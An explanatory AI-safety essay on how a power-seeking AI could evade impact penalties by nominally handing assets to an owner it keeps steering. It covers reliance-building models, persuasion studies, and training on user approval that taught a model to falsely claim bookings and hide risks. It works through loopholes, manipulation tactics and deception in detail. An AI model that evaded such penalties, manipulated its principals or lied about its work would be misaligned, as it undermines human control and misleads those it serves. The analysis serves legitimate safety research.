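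### The warehouse in numbers

The following figures are invented for illustration. They show how the measured gain depends on what the designers assume about the owner.

The AI could collect the generators with probability 0.10 without the network and 0.90 with direct control of it. For simplicity, the example compares the finished network with a world where the AI never built it, and leaves out the division in the AUP formula. If the AI keeps the passwords, its measured gain is 0.80.

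Now suppose the AI hands them over, and the owner follows its request with probability $c$. If she follows it, the AI does as well as it would with direct control. If she refuses, its chance is 0.10 again. Overall, its chance is

$$0.90\,c + 0.10\,(1-c) = 0.10 + 0.80\,c,$$

so the measured gain is $0.80c$. The AI's own goal is to raise the company's output by some target amount. Its chances there start from the same point, 0.10 without the network and 0.90 with direct control.

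| Who has the passwords, and what the designers assume | Measured gain on the auxiliary goal | AI's gain on its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps them | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The owner, who refuses every request | 0 | 0 to 0.80, depending on what she really does |
| The owner, who follows 70% of requests of any kind | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The owner, who follows 5% of requests unrelated to the task and 95% of those related to it | 0.04 | 0.76 |

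Designers could unknowingly assume that the owner refuses everything. To calculate attainable utility, a program has to simulate what would happen if the AI pursued the auxiliary goal. If the simulated owner keeps to her routine whatever the AI tells her, the calculation leaves out the AI's influence over her, and signing the deeds over to her reduces the measured gain to zero.

If the designers correctly predict that she follows 70% of all requests, the handover doesn't benefit the AI. Compared with keeping the passwords, it lowers both the AI's measured gain and its chance of achieving its own goal by 0.24.

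The last row is the dangerous one, because the penalty can almost disappear even when the designers' prediction is correct. Suppose the AI maximizes its chance of achieving its own goal minus λ times the measured gain. It scores 0.10 if it builds nothing and 0.90 − 0.80λ if it builds the network and keeps it, so between these options it builds nothing at any λ above 1. If it builds the network for the selectively compliant owner, it scores 0.86 − 0.04λ, and λ would have to exceed 19 to stop it.

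The figure of 19 is the owner's compliance on the task, 0.95, divided by her compliance on the goal the designers test, 0.05. Raising λ that far would make the AI useless. At λ = 20, any action that raised the AI's chance of collecting the generators by 0.05, as learning the region's roads might, would incur a penalty of 1, equal to the value of certain success at the task.

So the loophole exists when the measure ignores the AI's influence over the owner or tests that influence only on goals she would refuse to serve.

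The designers could add auxiliary goals closer to the task. Suppose they use ten goals, one of which is to double the stock in the northern depot. The owner would follow 95% of requests that serve this goal but refuse nearly all requests that serve the other nine. The average gain is then (9 × 0.04 + 0.76)/10, or about 0.11, and a λ of about 7 is enough to stop the AI. This is better than 19 but still far more than the λ of 1 that stops an AI from keeping the network for itself.

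A commenter on Turner's 2018 post described the problem in general terms. An agent might find a plan that serves its own goal well, leaves it exactly as able to achieve every other goal as doing nothing would, and still isn't what people want. Turner had proved that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve some other goal, so the penalty would never be exactly zero if the designers could include every computable goal. But the proof doesn't establish how large the change is or how many goals it affects, and in the warehouse example a single affected goal among ten makes little difference to the average.

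Turner expected a random set of goals to be enough in practice for advanced agents, because he thought of power as something that helps with almost any goal, as money and computing capacity do. But the trust of an owner who listens to the AI only about warehouses helps a great deal with one goal and little with the rest.

The measured gain of 0.04 may be too low even for the generators, because the 5% might come from a record of plain requests that the AI made once and then dropped. An AI that did its best to get the generators, as attainable utility assumes, could ask every week. If each request had an independent 5% chance, the owner would agree at least once in ten weeks with probability 0.40, and the measured gain would be 0.32. This overstates the effect of asking again, since an owner who has refused nine times will probably refuse a tenth time.

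The AI might do better by lying to her, for example by saying that the warehouses need generators in case of power cuts. The request would then look like part of the task. If she treats it like any other recommendation about the warehouses, she follows it with probability 0.95 and the measured gain is 0.76. A measure that included the most persuasive thing the AI could say would therefore come close to closing the loophole, but to calculate it, the designers would need to know how the owner would respond to lies she hasn't yet been told.

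### Honest advice and manipulation get the same score

Turner's own-goal penalty, which replaces the auxiliary goals with the AI's own task goal, does penalize the AI for power it holds through a selectively compliant owner. The AI's gain on that goal is 0.76, compared with 0.80 if it had kept the passwords, so signing over the deeds barely reduces the penalty.

But suppose two companies each have such an AI, and both owners follow 95% of their AI's recommendations. The first AI lays out the options fairly, including the ones that would shrink the network, and the owner usually agrees because the advice is good. The second AI leaves out every option that would shrink the network. Both AIs have gained 0.76 and incur the same penalty, because the formula includes the probability that the owner agrees but not her reasons for agreeing.

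The penalty measures what each AI could do. It would no longer measure this if a record of what each AI actually said replaced the formula's estimate. If the first owner has come to trust her AI, it could probably deceive her as successfully as the second AI deceives its owner, and the penalty applies to that ability even if the AI never uses it.

An AI can incur the same penalty with no influence at all. Suppose a third owner takes the passwords, hires a good logistics manager and never consults the AI again. The company then reaches its output target with probability 0.86. If the AI's reward counts output no matter who produces it, the probability that the AI's goal is achieved has again risen from 0.10 to 0.86. Yet the AI has really given up its power, since it has no say in how the company uses the warehouses. A λ high enough to stop the second AI from building its network would also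 stop the other two.

The own-goal penalty applies to the manipulator, the honest adviser and the AI that has left the company alone. The auxiliary-goal penalty fails differently, because it is almost zero for the manipulator.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Turner came across the problem of human helpers before he invented AUP, while he was trying to penalize agents for their effects on the world. He found that an agent penalized for everything that happens has a reason to stop people from doing things. But if designers exempt the effects of other people's choices, the agent has a reason to "get the other agents to do its dirty work", as he summarized it in *Towards a New Impact Measure*.

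Turner considered threats as one method. An agent might force someone at gunpoint to break a vase, or it might do something else, after which the person decides to break the vase for their own reasons. He could not see how to tell these cases apart without making value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

He called this kind of evasion scapegoating and wrote in the 2018 post, "Clearly, AUP has no scapegoating incentive." AUP's penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame for an effect, so an agent can't reduce it by shifting the blame. He also argued that an agent should be penalized about as much for creating a powerful successor as for being that successor. Both arguments work if the agent could direct the other party toward the auxiliary goals. They fail for an owner who would refuse 95% of such requests, and Armstrong later used subagents to show that they can fail for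 robots too.

In the discussion of AUP that followed, one commenter described something close to the human version. An AI persuades its operator to run a program that takes over the world on behalf of the AI's goal but is designed to leave the AI's ability to achieve all other goals unchanged. The commenter distinguished between an AI that gains enough trust to do anything, which AUP would penalize, and one that gains enough trust to do one particular thing, which AUP might not penalize. The owner who follows advice only about her warehouses gives the second kind of trust.

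Turner doubted that a takeover could leave the AI's other abilities unchanged, since it would at least make the AI's existence more secure. For plans that got around this, he relied on an additional rule he called *intent verification*. In its simplest version, an agent receives a prohibitive penalty for any action that doesn't make its own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The rule is meant to catch steps whose only purpose is to reduce the power penalty.

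In the warehouse example, the rule would forbid signing over a finished network, because that step lowers the AI's chance of reaching its output target from 0.90 to 0.86. It would also forbid a sincere handover that lowered the AI's chance by the same amount. But it would not stop an AI that bought everything in the owner's name from the start, because each purchase could bring that AI closer to its target and there would be no separate handover to forbid.

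In 2020, another reader asked Turner how AUP would prevent an agent from getting "someone else" to fill the world with paperclips while its own power stayed the same. Turner answered that this plan would make the agent better able to have paperclips maximized, so the idea behind AUP would penalize it. His own-goal penalty relies on the same reasoning. Both have the same weakness, because a person who makes paperclips on an honest agent's advice also makes that agent better able to have them made.

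A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the penalty has a loophole because "it does not distinguish between humans and sub-agents". They gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on Carl's age and much else, and the commenter expected a robust penalty to need similar detail about the world it operates in. Turner disagreed. He considered responsibility a distraction when measuring impact, and thought the evidence already showed that simple measures work in complex environments.

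None of these discussions contains the full argument about nominal transfer. The commenter's example of the operator comes closest, but in that example the AI needs the operator's agreement only once, and a new program then does the rest. The warehouse AI needs the owner to keep agreeing for as long as it wants to use the network.

The AUP experiments do not show a trained system doing this either. In the 2018 post, the main agents planned their moves with access to the simulator instead of learning from experience. One gridworld includes a person about to eat sushi, but that person can't own anything or take advice.

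## How an AI can keep steering the person who owns the assets

Once the owner has the passwords, the AI can use the warehouses only through her. It can tell her what to do, or it can leave the decision to her but choose what she sees, for example by showing her only three of thirty suitable suppliers. It also benefits from her lack of skill, because if she never learned to run the network, she takes a risk whenever she ignores the only adviser that can.

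Advice is the channel with the most developed theory. The example of the driver who stops checking directions comes from a mathematical model that Oberman published in August 2026. He was responding to boxing, an old safety proposal that lets an AI answer questions but gives it no other way to act. Its rationale is that people can always ignore an answer. In Oberman's model, the AI's messages change how often people ignore its answers.

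### Reliance that grows with use

The person and the AI meet in rounds, which for the warehouse owner are Mondays. In round $t$ the business is in state $x_t$, the AI sends message $m_t$, and the person's reliance, the share of her decisions that follow the AI's advice, is $\varepsilon_t$. The probability that the next state is some particular state $y$ is then a mixture of two others:

$$P(x_{t+1}=y)=\varepsilon_t\,D(y\mid x_t,m_t)+(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(y\mid x_t)$$

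$T_0$ describes what happens if the owner does what she would have done without the AI, and $D$ describes what happens if she does what the message directs. With a reliance of 0.2, she follows the AI on one Monday in five, on average, and otherwise acts as she would have without it.

Her reliance also changes from one round to the next:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

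Here $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is the share of reliance that fades each round. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ is the independence she has left, so her reliance grows more slowly as it rises. If no reliance fades, a message with $\eta=0.01$ raises her reliance from 0.2 to 0.208.

An AI's message can make the owner more reliant on the AI, whatever advice it contains. Suppose the AI praises an order the owner was about to place and suggests that she check the next one with it too. She places the order as planned, but she is a little more likely to consult the AI next time.

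Oberman measures a person's power by what she could still secure if the AI used its messages against her. He calls this her *guaranteed value*:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

The owner picks a plan $\pi$ for the occasions when she doesn't defer to the AI, and the AI picks the messages $\sigma$ that harm the plan most. $V$ is the total value of what follows, judged by the owner's goal $u$. Her plan can't use any information from the messages, and her reliance stays at $\varepsilon$ throughout the calculation.

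In his smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. The hard task might be comparing suppliers' bids, and the easy one might be renewing the contract with the supplier the AI favors. On her own, she always chooses the hard task. If the AI always pushes for the renewal, she gives in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, so her guaranteed value is $1-\varepsilon$ per round.

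Her guaranteed value falls just as far if the AI is kind. An AI that always recommended comparing the bids would do her no harm, but she would have followed it equally often if it had recommended the renewal. Like the own-goal penalty, this measure doesn't distinguish an honest adviser from a manipulator.

Relying more on the AI can never raise the guaranteed value, as long as the AI can recommend anything the person could do by herself. The proof is that an AI with more influence than it needs can offset the excess by recommending what she was going to do anyway, so it can reproduce the effect of any less influential AI. The worst it can do is therefore at least as bad.

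The total loss of guaranteed value is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ per step, as for the delivery robot, an owner who follows one suggestion in twenty ($\varepsilon=0.05$) might lose up to half the value at stake, or 5 out of a possible 10. The loss can be this large because one bad decision can reduce what she gets in every later round.

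### When building reliance pays

In each round of this model, the AI's reward is the approval it receives, $q(m)+\alpha\varepsilon$, where $q(m)$ is the approval that the message earns by its content and $\alpha\varepsilon$ is a bonus that grows with the user's reliance on the AI. Oberman reasons that a user who already defers to the AI will question a given answer less and rate it higher. The AI can either give the most helpful answer or send a message that builds reliance but is slightly less useful and earns $c$ less approval.

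He works through a case with $c=0.1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, in which reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade. One reliance-building message costs the AI 0.1 now and earns it an extra 0.01 in every later round. With $\gamma=0.95$, those later gains add up to 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19, so the message pays. With $\gamma=0.90$ they add up to only 0.09, and the AI does better to just answer. The *patience threshold*, above which building reliance pays, is

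$$\gamma^*=\frac{c}{\alpha\eta+c(1-\delta)},$$

which is about 0.909 here. Fading raises it. If 5% of reliance faded every round, the threshold would be 0.952, and the AI with $\gamma=0.95$ would never start.

If reliance doesn't fade, that AI builds it for a while and then stops by itself. Each message turns 1% of the owner's remaining independence into reliance, so the AI's later gain per message is 0.19 × (1 − ε). Once reliance ε reaches about 0.47, after 64 rounds, that gain no longer makes up for the 0.1 the AI gives up per message. With one round each Monday, the owner ends up following nearly half of the AI's recommendations after about 15 months, and from then on the AI gives her the most helpful answers it can. A more patient AI, with $\gamma=0.99$, continues until reliance reaches about 0.90.

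Now suppose that a reset returns reliance to zero at the end of every session. In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round produces gains over the 14 later rounds that total 0.097. This is slightly less than what the AI loses by sending the message, so the best policy never builds reliance. In a session of 16 rounds, the gains total 0.102, which is more than the loss, so the best policy does build reliance.

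The change at 16 rounds is small, since only one such message is worth sending and it raises reliance to just 0.01. The change is larger in longer sessions. By the same arithmetic, an AI reset once a year, or every 52 rounds, would spend the first 28 rounds building reliance and raise it to about 0.25.

The warehouse AI's reward depends on the company's output, not on approval. But the calculation still applies if $\alpha$ is the extra output the AI expects when the owner follows its recommendations instead of her own ideas, and $c$ is the output it gives up to make her more reliant on it. An AI that is sure it knows better than she does would estimate a high $\alpha$, which lowers the patience threshold.

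### What a check, a cap and a reset can do

Before launch, designers might verify that people rarely follow the AI's advice and that no single message can change much. Oberman proves that this gives no lasting protection. Every message passes such a check, because the check allows each one to shift the person's behavior by as much as her current reliance, and no message can shift it by more than that. Meanwhile, her reliance moves away from the value the designers measured. In the worked example, it goes from zero at launch to 0.47 after 64 rounds.

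Designers also can't fix this by calculating a safe starting value, because a sufficiently patient AI will eventually cause a loss above any limit they infer from reliance at launch. A stricter check could hold every message to the launch value for as long as the AI runs, but that would be a continuing restriction, not a test at deployment. It would still miss a message that recommends what the person had already planned while building reliance.

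The result also matters for testing. The same AI with the same reward would just answer questions in short sessions but would cultivate its users in long ones, so a developer who tested it only in short conversations would see nothing wrong.

A cap keeps reliance at or below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. For example, the owner's company could require a manager to decide four orders in five without seeing the AI's recommendation, which would hold reliance at or below 0.2. In the example with the two tasks, the owner's guaranteed value would then never fall below 0.8 per round. The general limit on her loss is much weaker. With $\gamma=0.95$ it is 400 times the cap, but she can't lose more than 20 in any case, so the limit is useful only if the cap is below 0.05. The AI also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

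A reset instead targets the AI's incentive to build reliance. If sessions are too short for the AI to benefit from the owner's reliance, an AI that plans well won't try to build it. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence the AI can have within a session, and the 15-round result assumes that the person starts each new session with no reliance on the AI. Wiping the AI's memory would not remove the owner's reliance, because the owner would still remember that its advice had been good.

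Neither safeguard undoes decisions that the AI has already influenced. Oberman shows this with a world that can change permanently from a good state to a bad one. Suppose the AI wants the owner to sign a twenty-year contract that she can't cancel, and recommends it every Monday. With reliance capped at 0.05, the chance that she still hasn't signed after a year is $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%. Resets don't prevent this either, because the AI can build up some influence in each session and she only has to sign once. A reset after she signs restores her independence but leaves the company bound by the contract.

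Both safeguards also make the AI less useful, because a cap restricts good advice as much as bad and a reset erases what the AI has learned about the business. They could still serve as conditions for treating a handover as genuine.

### What the model leaves out

The paper is a preprint with no data, and Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature. Reliance in the equation depends on how engaging the AI's messages are, not on whether its advice was good. An owner who had run out of stock twice on the AI's advice would probably follow it less, but in the model she follows it more. Oberman chose this as a worst case, so figures such as the 64 rounds illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how fast it works.

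In the model, the person either obeys a message or does what she would have done anyway. She can't learn from a recommendation and make a better plan of her own, the way a driver can guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. Her skill also stays fixed in the model, whereas a real person who hasn't planned a delivery for two years will have got worse at it, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore that skill.

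The owner's wishes are also fixed in the model. Suppose she had hoped to sell half the warehouses and retire, but the AI persuades her that she would be miserable without them, so she willingly keeps them. The AI has got its way, but the model has no term for this change in her wishes, and Oberman leaves it to later work.

The model's most important simplification, for a power penalty, is that it uses one number, ε, for every kind of advice. The owner who makes the loophole possible trusts the AI about warehouses and little else, so describing her would require a separate ε for each subject.

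### How much a conversation can change

Researchers have tested parts of this mechanism separately, but none of their experiments gave an AI a power penalty or had it sign assets over to someone it then advised. They therefore provide evidence about the individual channels but not the loophole as a whole.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems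 raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems owed much of their lead to how much they could write. They sent almost 300 words within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false.

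The warehouse owner could apply this result by asking for one page of advice every Monday and refusing to discuss it in a live chat. Like Oberman's cap, this limit would be set outside the conversation, but it would restrict how much the AI writes to her, not how much she relies on it. It would reduce the AI's advantage, but the restricted AI systems were still as persuasive as the best-prepared humans.

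The effects of one conversation mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the fourth experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when an AI persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did, but there was no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

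An AI that talks to the owner every week doesn't need its effects to last for months. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen an effect, as a model of growing reliance assumes. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders and had almost nothing at stake. An owner has more reason to be careful about a warehouse than about £1, but she has also had months of good advice that make her trust the AI.

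An AI can also steer a choice without arguing for anything. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, but 61.2% did when an AI had instructions to promote those books. Most of them didn't notice the promotion, and explicit "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. When the researchers told the AI to hide the promotion, fewer than 10% detected it.

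The owner's choice among suppliers has the same structure, since she picks from options that the AI describes to her. But choosing an e-book matters much less than choosing a supplier, and the people in the experiment had no accountant to ask. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial closer to business decisions, in which 233 people made financial and emotional choices with an AI that was either neutral or had a hidden objective. The AIs with hidden objectives shifted people's choices, and an AI given only the objective did this as well as one also given established psychological tactics.

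People also report acting on AI advice in their own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

### When people overrule the AI

An owner who can refuse any recommendation keeps control only if she refuses the ones she should. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

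The researchers also varied how they presented the advice. In one version, people overrode 32% of the correct recommendations and 44% of the incorrect ones. In another, they overrode 23% and 35%. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI's advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. If a company made its owner more skeptical in general, she might therefore avoid some bad recommendations but also reject many good ones.

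Expertise helps somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, compares experienced tutors with ordinary online participants. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the online participants also got the answer wrong about 76% of the time, and the tutors 66%. Some of them would have made the same mistakes unaided, but people who saw no suggestions did significantly better. These figures suggest that an owner who understood logistics would be only a little harder to mislead than one who didn't.

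Other experiments found the opposite problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams in a question-answering contest missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI help, while the AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. But that rate rose above 10% when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Checking her AI's plans with another AI would give the owner false confidence if both made the same mistake.

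In all these experiments the wrong advice was a mistake, but the warehouse AI would choose when to be wrong. It could give excellent advice on everything except selling the warehouses, so an owner who checked its past recommendations would find good reason to trust it.

### Reliance in everyday use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people hand their decisions over to an AI when nobody has asked them to, which laboratory studies can't show. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or take over decisions that depended on their values.

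The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The classifier found evidence that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In some of these, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written, and regretted it almost at once. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

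Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a lower limit, since users don't always notice that an AI has misled them, and those who do don't always come back to complain. They could study only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone's reliance over months. Over 95% of their classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many "mild" cases could have been rated "moderate".

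These figures might not include the warehouse owner. The lowest rating for lost decisions covers help with low-stakes or technical tasks, and which depot should hold the spare tires looks like a technical question. It becomes clear whether the answer depends on her values only after many Mondays, when all the answers have favored a larger network.

The study also defines losing power differently from Oberman. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered when their beliefs are false or when their judgments or actions don't fit their own values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS does not count. By that standard, the driver who can no longer find the route has lost nothing as long as the directions take him where he wants to go, but Oberman would say he has lost control because the same directions could take him somewhere else. Oberman's measure would therefore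 count an owner as having lost power even if his AI were honest, while Sharma and colleagues' measure would not count an owner whose AI had influence over him but had not yet used it.

### Learning to manipulate for approval

The incentive in Oberman's model depends on users giving more approval to an AI they rely on. Some evidence suggests they do. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live-chat experiment in which people who received sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree with the user, rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

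These results are in one way worse than the model's assumptions. In the model, the AI loses some approval in the same round when it sends a message that builds reliance, and that loss makes short sessions safe. If flattering messages earn more approval immediately, the AI has no loss to recover, so the patience threshold falls to zero and even a two-round session gives the AI a reason to build reliance. However, flattery is not the same as reliance, and neither study measured how often people followed the AI's advice afterward.

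In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what an AI learns when training rewards it for pleasing users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on approval from simulated users in conversations of one or two exchanges. In one scenario, users asked the AI to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the AI learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

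In another scenario, simulated users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave the AI better ratings later in the conversation. The AI learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It got its reward by changing what users did, as the warehouse AI would. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup was unrealistic, but the AI learned to do this without a long relationship with the user or an instruction to manipulate anyone.

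When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the AI also learned to recognize them from their descriptions and treated nearly everyone else properly. This made the harmful behavior hard to find with tests on ordinary users. An AI that adapted to one owner in this way could seem harmless to everyone else who checked it, because they would not respond to it as the owner does. However, the simulated users were easier to read than a real owner, because the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the AI.

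The researchers then tried adding safety examples to the training, which reduced the harmful behavior only a little but made the AI score better on safety tests. Having another AI remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes taught the AI subtler manipulation. All of these results came from a small model from 2024, so they show that training on approval can produce manipulation but don't measure how often it does so in current systems.

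Developers can also test directly whether an assistant leaves decisions to its users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) sent 3,000 simulated requests to 25 language models and had another model grade the replies. The benchmark covers six behaviors, including whether the assistant helps people learn and whether it declines to make major life decisions for them. Overall, support for users' agency was low to moderate. The researchers warn against treating the scores as objective, because people disagree about which replies support someone's agency.

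One of the six tests resembles the case of the owner who wants to sell half her warehouses and retire. The simulated user has an unusual preference, such as a liking for palindromes, and has to choose between satisfying it and having more money. The assistant does badly if it steers the user toward the money instead of accepting the preference. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test. An assistant that steers users this way could keep the owner from selling just by reminding her every Monday how profitable the warehouses are, even if it had no plan to hold on to power.

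## Measuring how much control the human principal has

AUP and the own-goal penalty both measure what the AI could do. Designers could instead measure what the owner can do. Her score should rise if she gains a network that she directs herself, but not if the AI directs it through her. Oberman's guaranteed value is one such measure, but it assumes that the AI uses its messages against her, so it gives an honest adviser and a manipulator the same score. Other measures account for what the AI would actually do.

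### Counting the goals a person can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power, roughly, by counting how many different goals that person could achieve. They propose making human power the AI's whole objective instead of giving it a task, but designers could also use the measure to check an AI that does have a task.

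A goal here is an event that the person might want, such as the company owning no warehouses by the end of the year. The event either happens or it doesn't, so her ability to bring it about is a probability between 0 and 1. Heitzig and Potham's AI considers a wide range of goals she might have and estimates how likely she would be to achieve each one if she wanted it. It does not try to find out which goal she actually has. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behavior.

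That estimate needs a model of how she would act. Heitzig and Potham assume that she sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise thinks about her choice but makes mistakes, so that she picks better actions more often than worse ones. Her power is then

$$W=\log_2\sum_{g}V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V(g)$ is the probability that she achieves goal $g$, and ζ is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so twice as many achievable goals give her one more bit.

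Suppose the owner can choose whether to keep or sell her warehouses. She can achieve either goal with probability 1, so the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. Now suppose she can only choose which of two coins to toss. The first coin decides whether the company expands in the north or the south, and the second decides whether it opens a shop or a website. She can get any one of the four outcomes with probability ½ by picking the right coin. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and she has 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 2, and she would have 1 bit, the same as in the warehouse example.

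The score can also be negative. If one of the four outcomes happens at random whatever she does, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = ¼, so her score is −2 bits.

### An owner who follows the AI

Suppose that every Monday the AI recommends keeping the warehouses. The owner has the deeds and the passwords, but her reliance is 0.95, so she acts on her own wishes in only one case out of twenty. She would keep the warehouses with probability 1 if she wanted to keep them, but sell them with probability only 0.05 if she wanted to sell. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 0.0025, which gives her about 0.004 bits, compared with 1 bit if she decided for herself. The measure therefore distinguishes a nominal transfer from a real one.

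Heitzig and Potham's measure can also identify an honest adviser. If the AI asks the owner what she wants and recommends accordingly, she can achieve either goal and has 1 bit, even though she follows the advice just as often. Unlike the own-goal penalty, the measure can make this distinction because it uses the AI's actual policy, including what the AI would recommend to an owner who wanted to sell. In their scheme, the AI calculates the score for its own use and has no other objective. But designers checking the warehouse AI would have to predict the recommendations of a system that might have a reason to hide them.

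Designers would also have to describe the owner correctly. If they model her as thinking through every decision herself, she gets the full bit. The 2025 version of the measure makes this mistake easy because the modeled owner, when she stops to think, expects the AI to do whatever would most hurt her goal within the limits of its promises. Such an owner would pay little attention to a recommendation. The real owner trusts the AI, and designers could include that trust only by modeling it as a habit.

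A large gain can also hide a loss of control. Suppose the owner could choose among four yearly plans at the old company, which gave her 2 bits, and the new network makes 64 plans possible. If she chose freely among them, she would have 6 bits. If she instead adopts the AI's favorite plan half the time, regardless of what she wants, the sum is 1 + 63 × ¼ = 16.75 and she has about 4.1 bits. If her reliance rises from 0.5 to 0.95, she has only 0.2 bits, less than the 2 she had at the old company.

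The half-reliant owner has gained 2.1 bits compared with the old company, so the network seems to have done something for her. But the AI still decides half of what happens to her company. To detect this, designers would have to compare her score with the 6 bits she would have if nobody steered her, so this measure needs a well-chosen baseline as much as AUP does.

Another weakness is that the formula treats all goals as equally important. Deciding whether to sell the warehouses counts as 1 bit, and so does deciding whether to paint the trucks red or blue. The bits from independent choices add up, so an AI could take over the decision about selling and offset the lost bit by letting the owner pick the color of the trucks.

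### Why promises raise the score

Heitzig and Potham model such a suspicious person to reward the AI for making commitments, and they say the assumption isn't meant to be realistic. If a person expects the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out, then ruling out an action can only improve her expectations or leave them unchanged, because the worst remaining action can't be worse than the worst one before.

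In the paper's example, an AI can do task A or task B, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the AI does task A without asking, she can achieve only one of the two goals, which gives her 0 bits. If the AI secretly plans to do A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, she has to pick at random and gets what she wants half the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 × (½)² = ½, so she has −1 bit, which is less than when the AI ignored her. If the AI labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, she has 1 bit, as long as she doesn't press the wrong button by mistake.

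The warehouse AI could make a promise of this kind by binding itself to put the warehouses on the market as soon as the owner enters a code. She would then know exactly how to get a sale without having to run the network herself. But the promise would cover only what the AI does after she enters the code, so the AI could still discourage her from entering it, for example by telling her every week that this is a bad year to sell.

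Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one person who never makes mistakes and an AI that can commit to anything, the AI does best to commit at once to the policy it would have followed anyway. They point out that nobody could take in the details of a complicated policy. An AI with only a few buttons would have to group the person's possible goals and offer one policy for each group, so the person would be choosing among policies the AI had written.

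### What an AI would do to raise the score

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a simulated person from the square she wants to reach. The robot wasn't told which square that was. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The simulated person can't take advice, so the result doesn't provide evidence about an AI that steers people.

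They worked out several other situations by hand, and some of the results are less reassuring. In one, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot immediately hands over the switches she can read, because this increases her power. It keeps the others, since they would be useless to her and handing them over would delay the next box. Each box therefore gives the person some power but gives the robot more.

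The same thing could happen in the warehouse network. The AI would hand over the deeds, the accounts and every control the owner understands, but keep the routing software, which she doesn't understand. It would end up with most of the control even though control was never its goal, and the owner's score would rise throughout.

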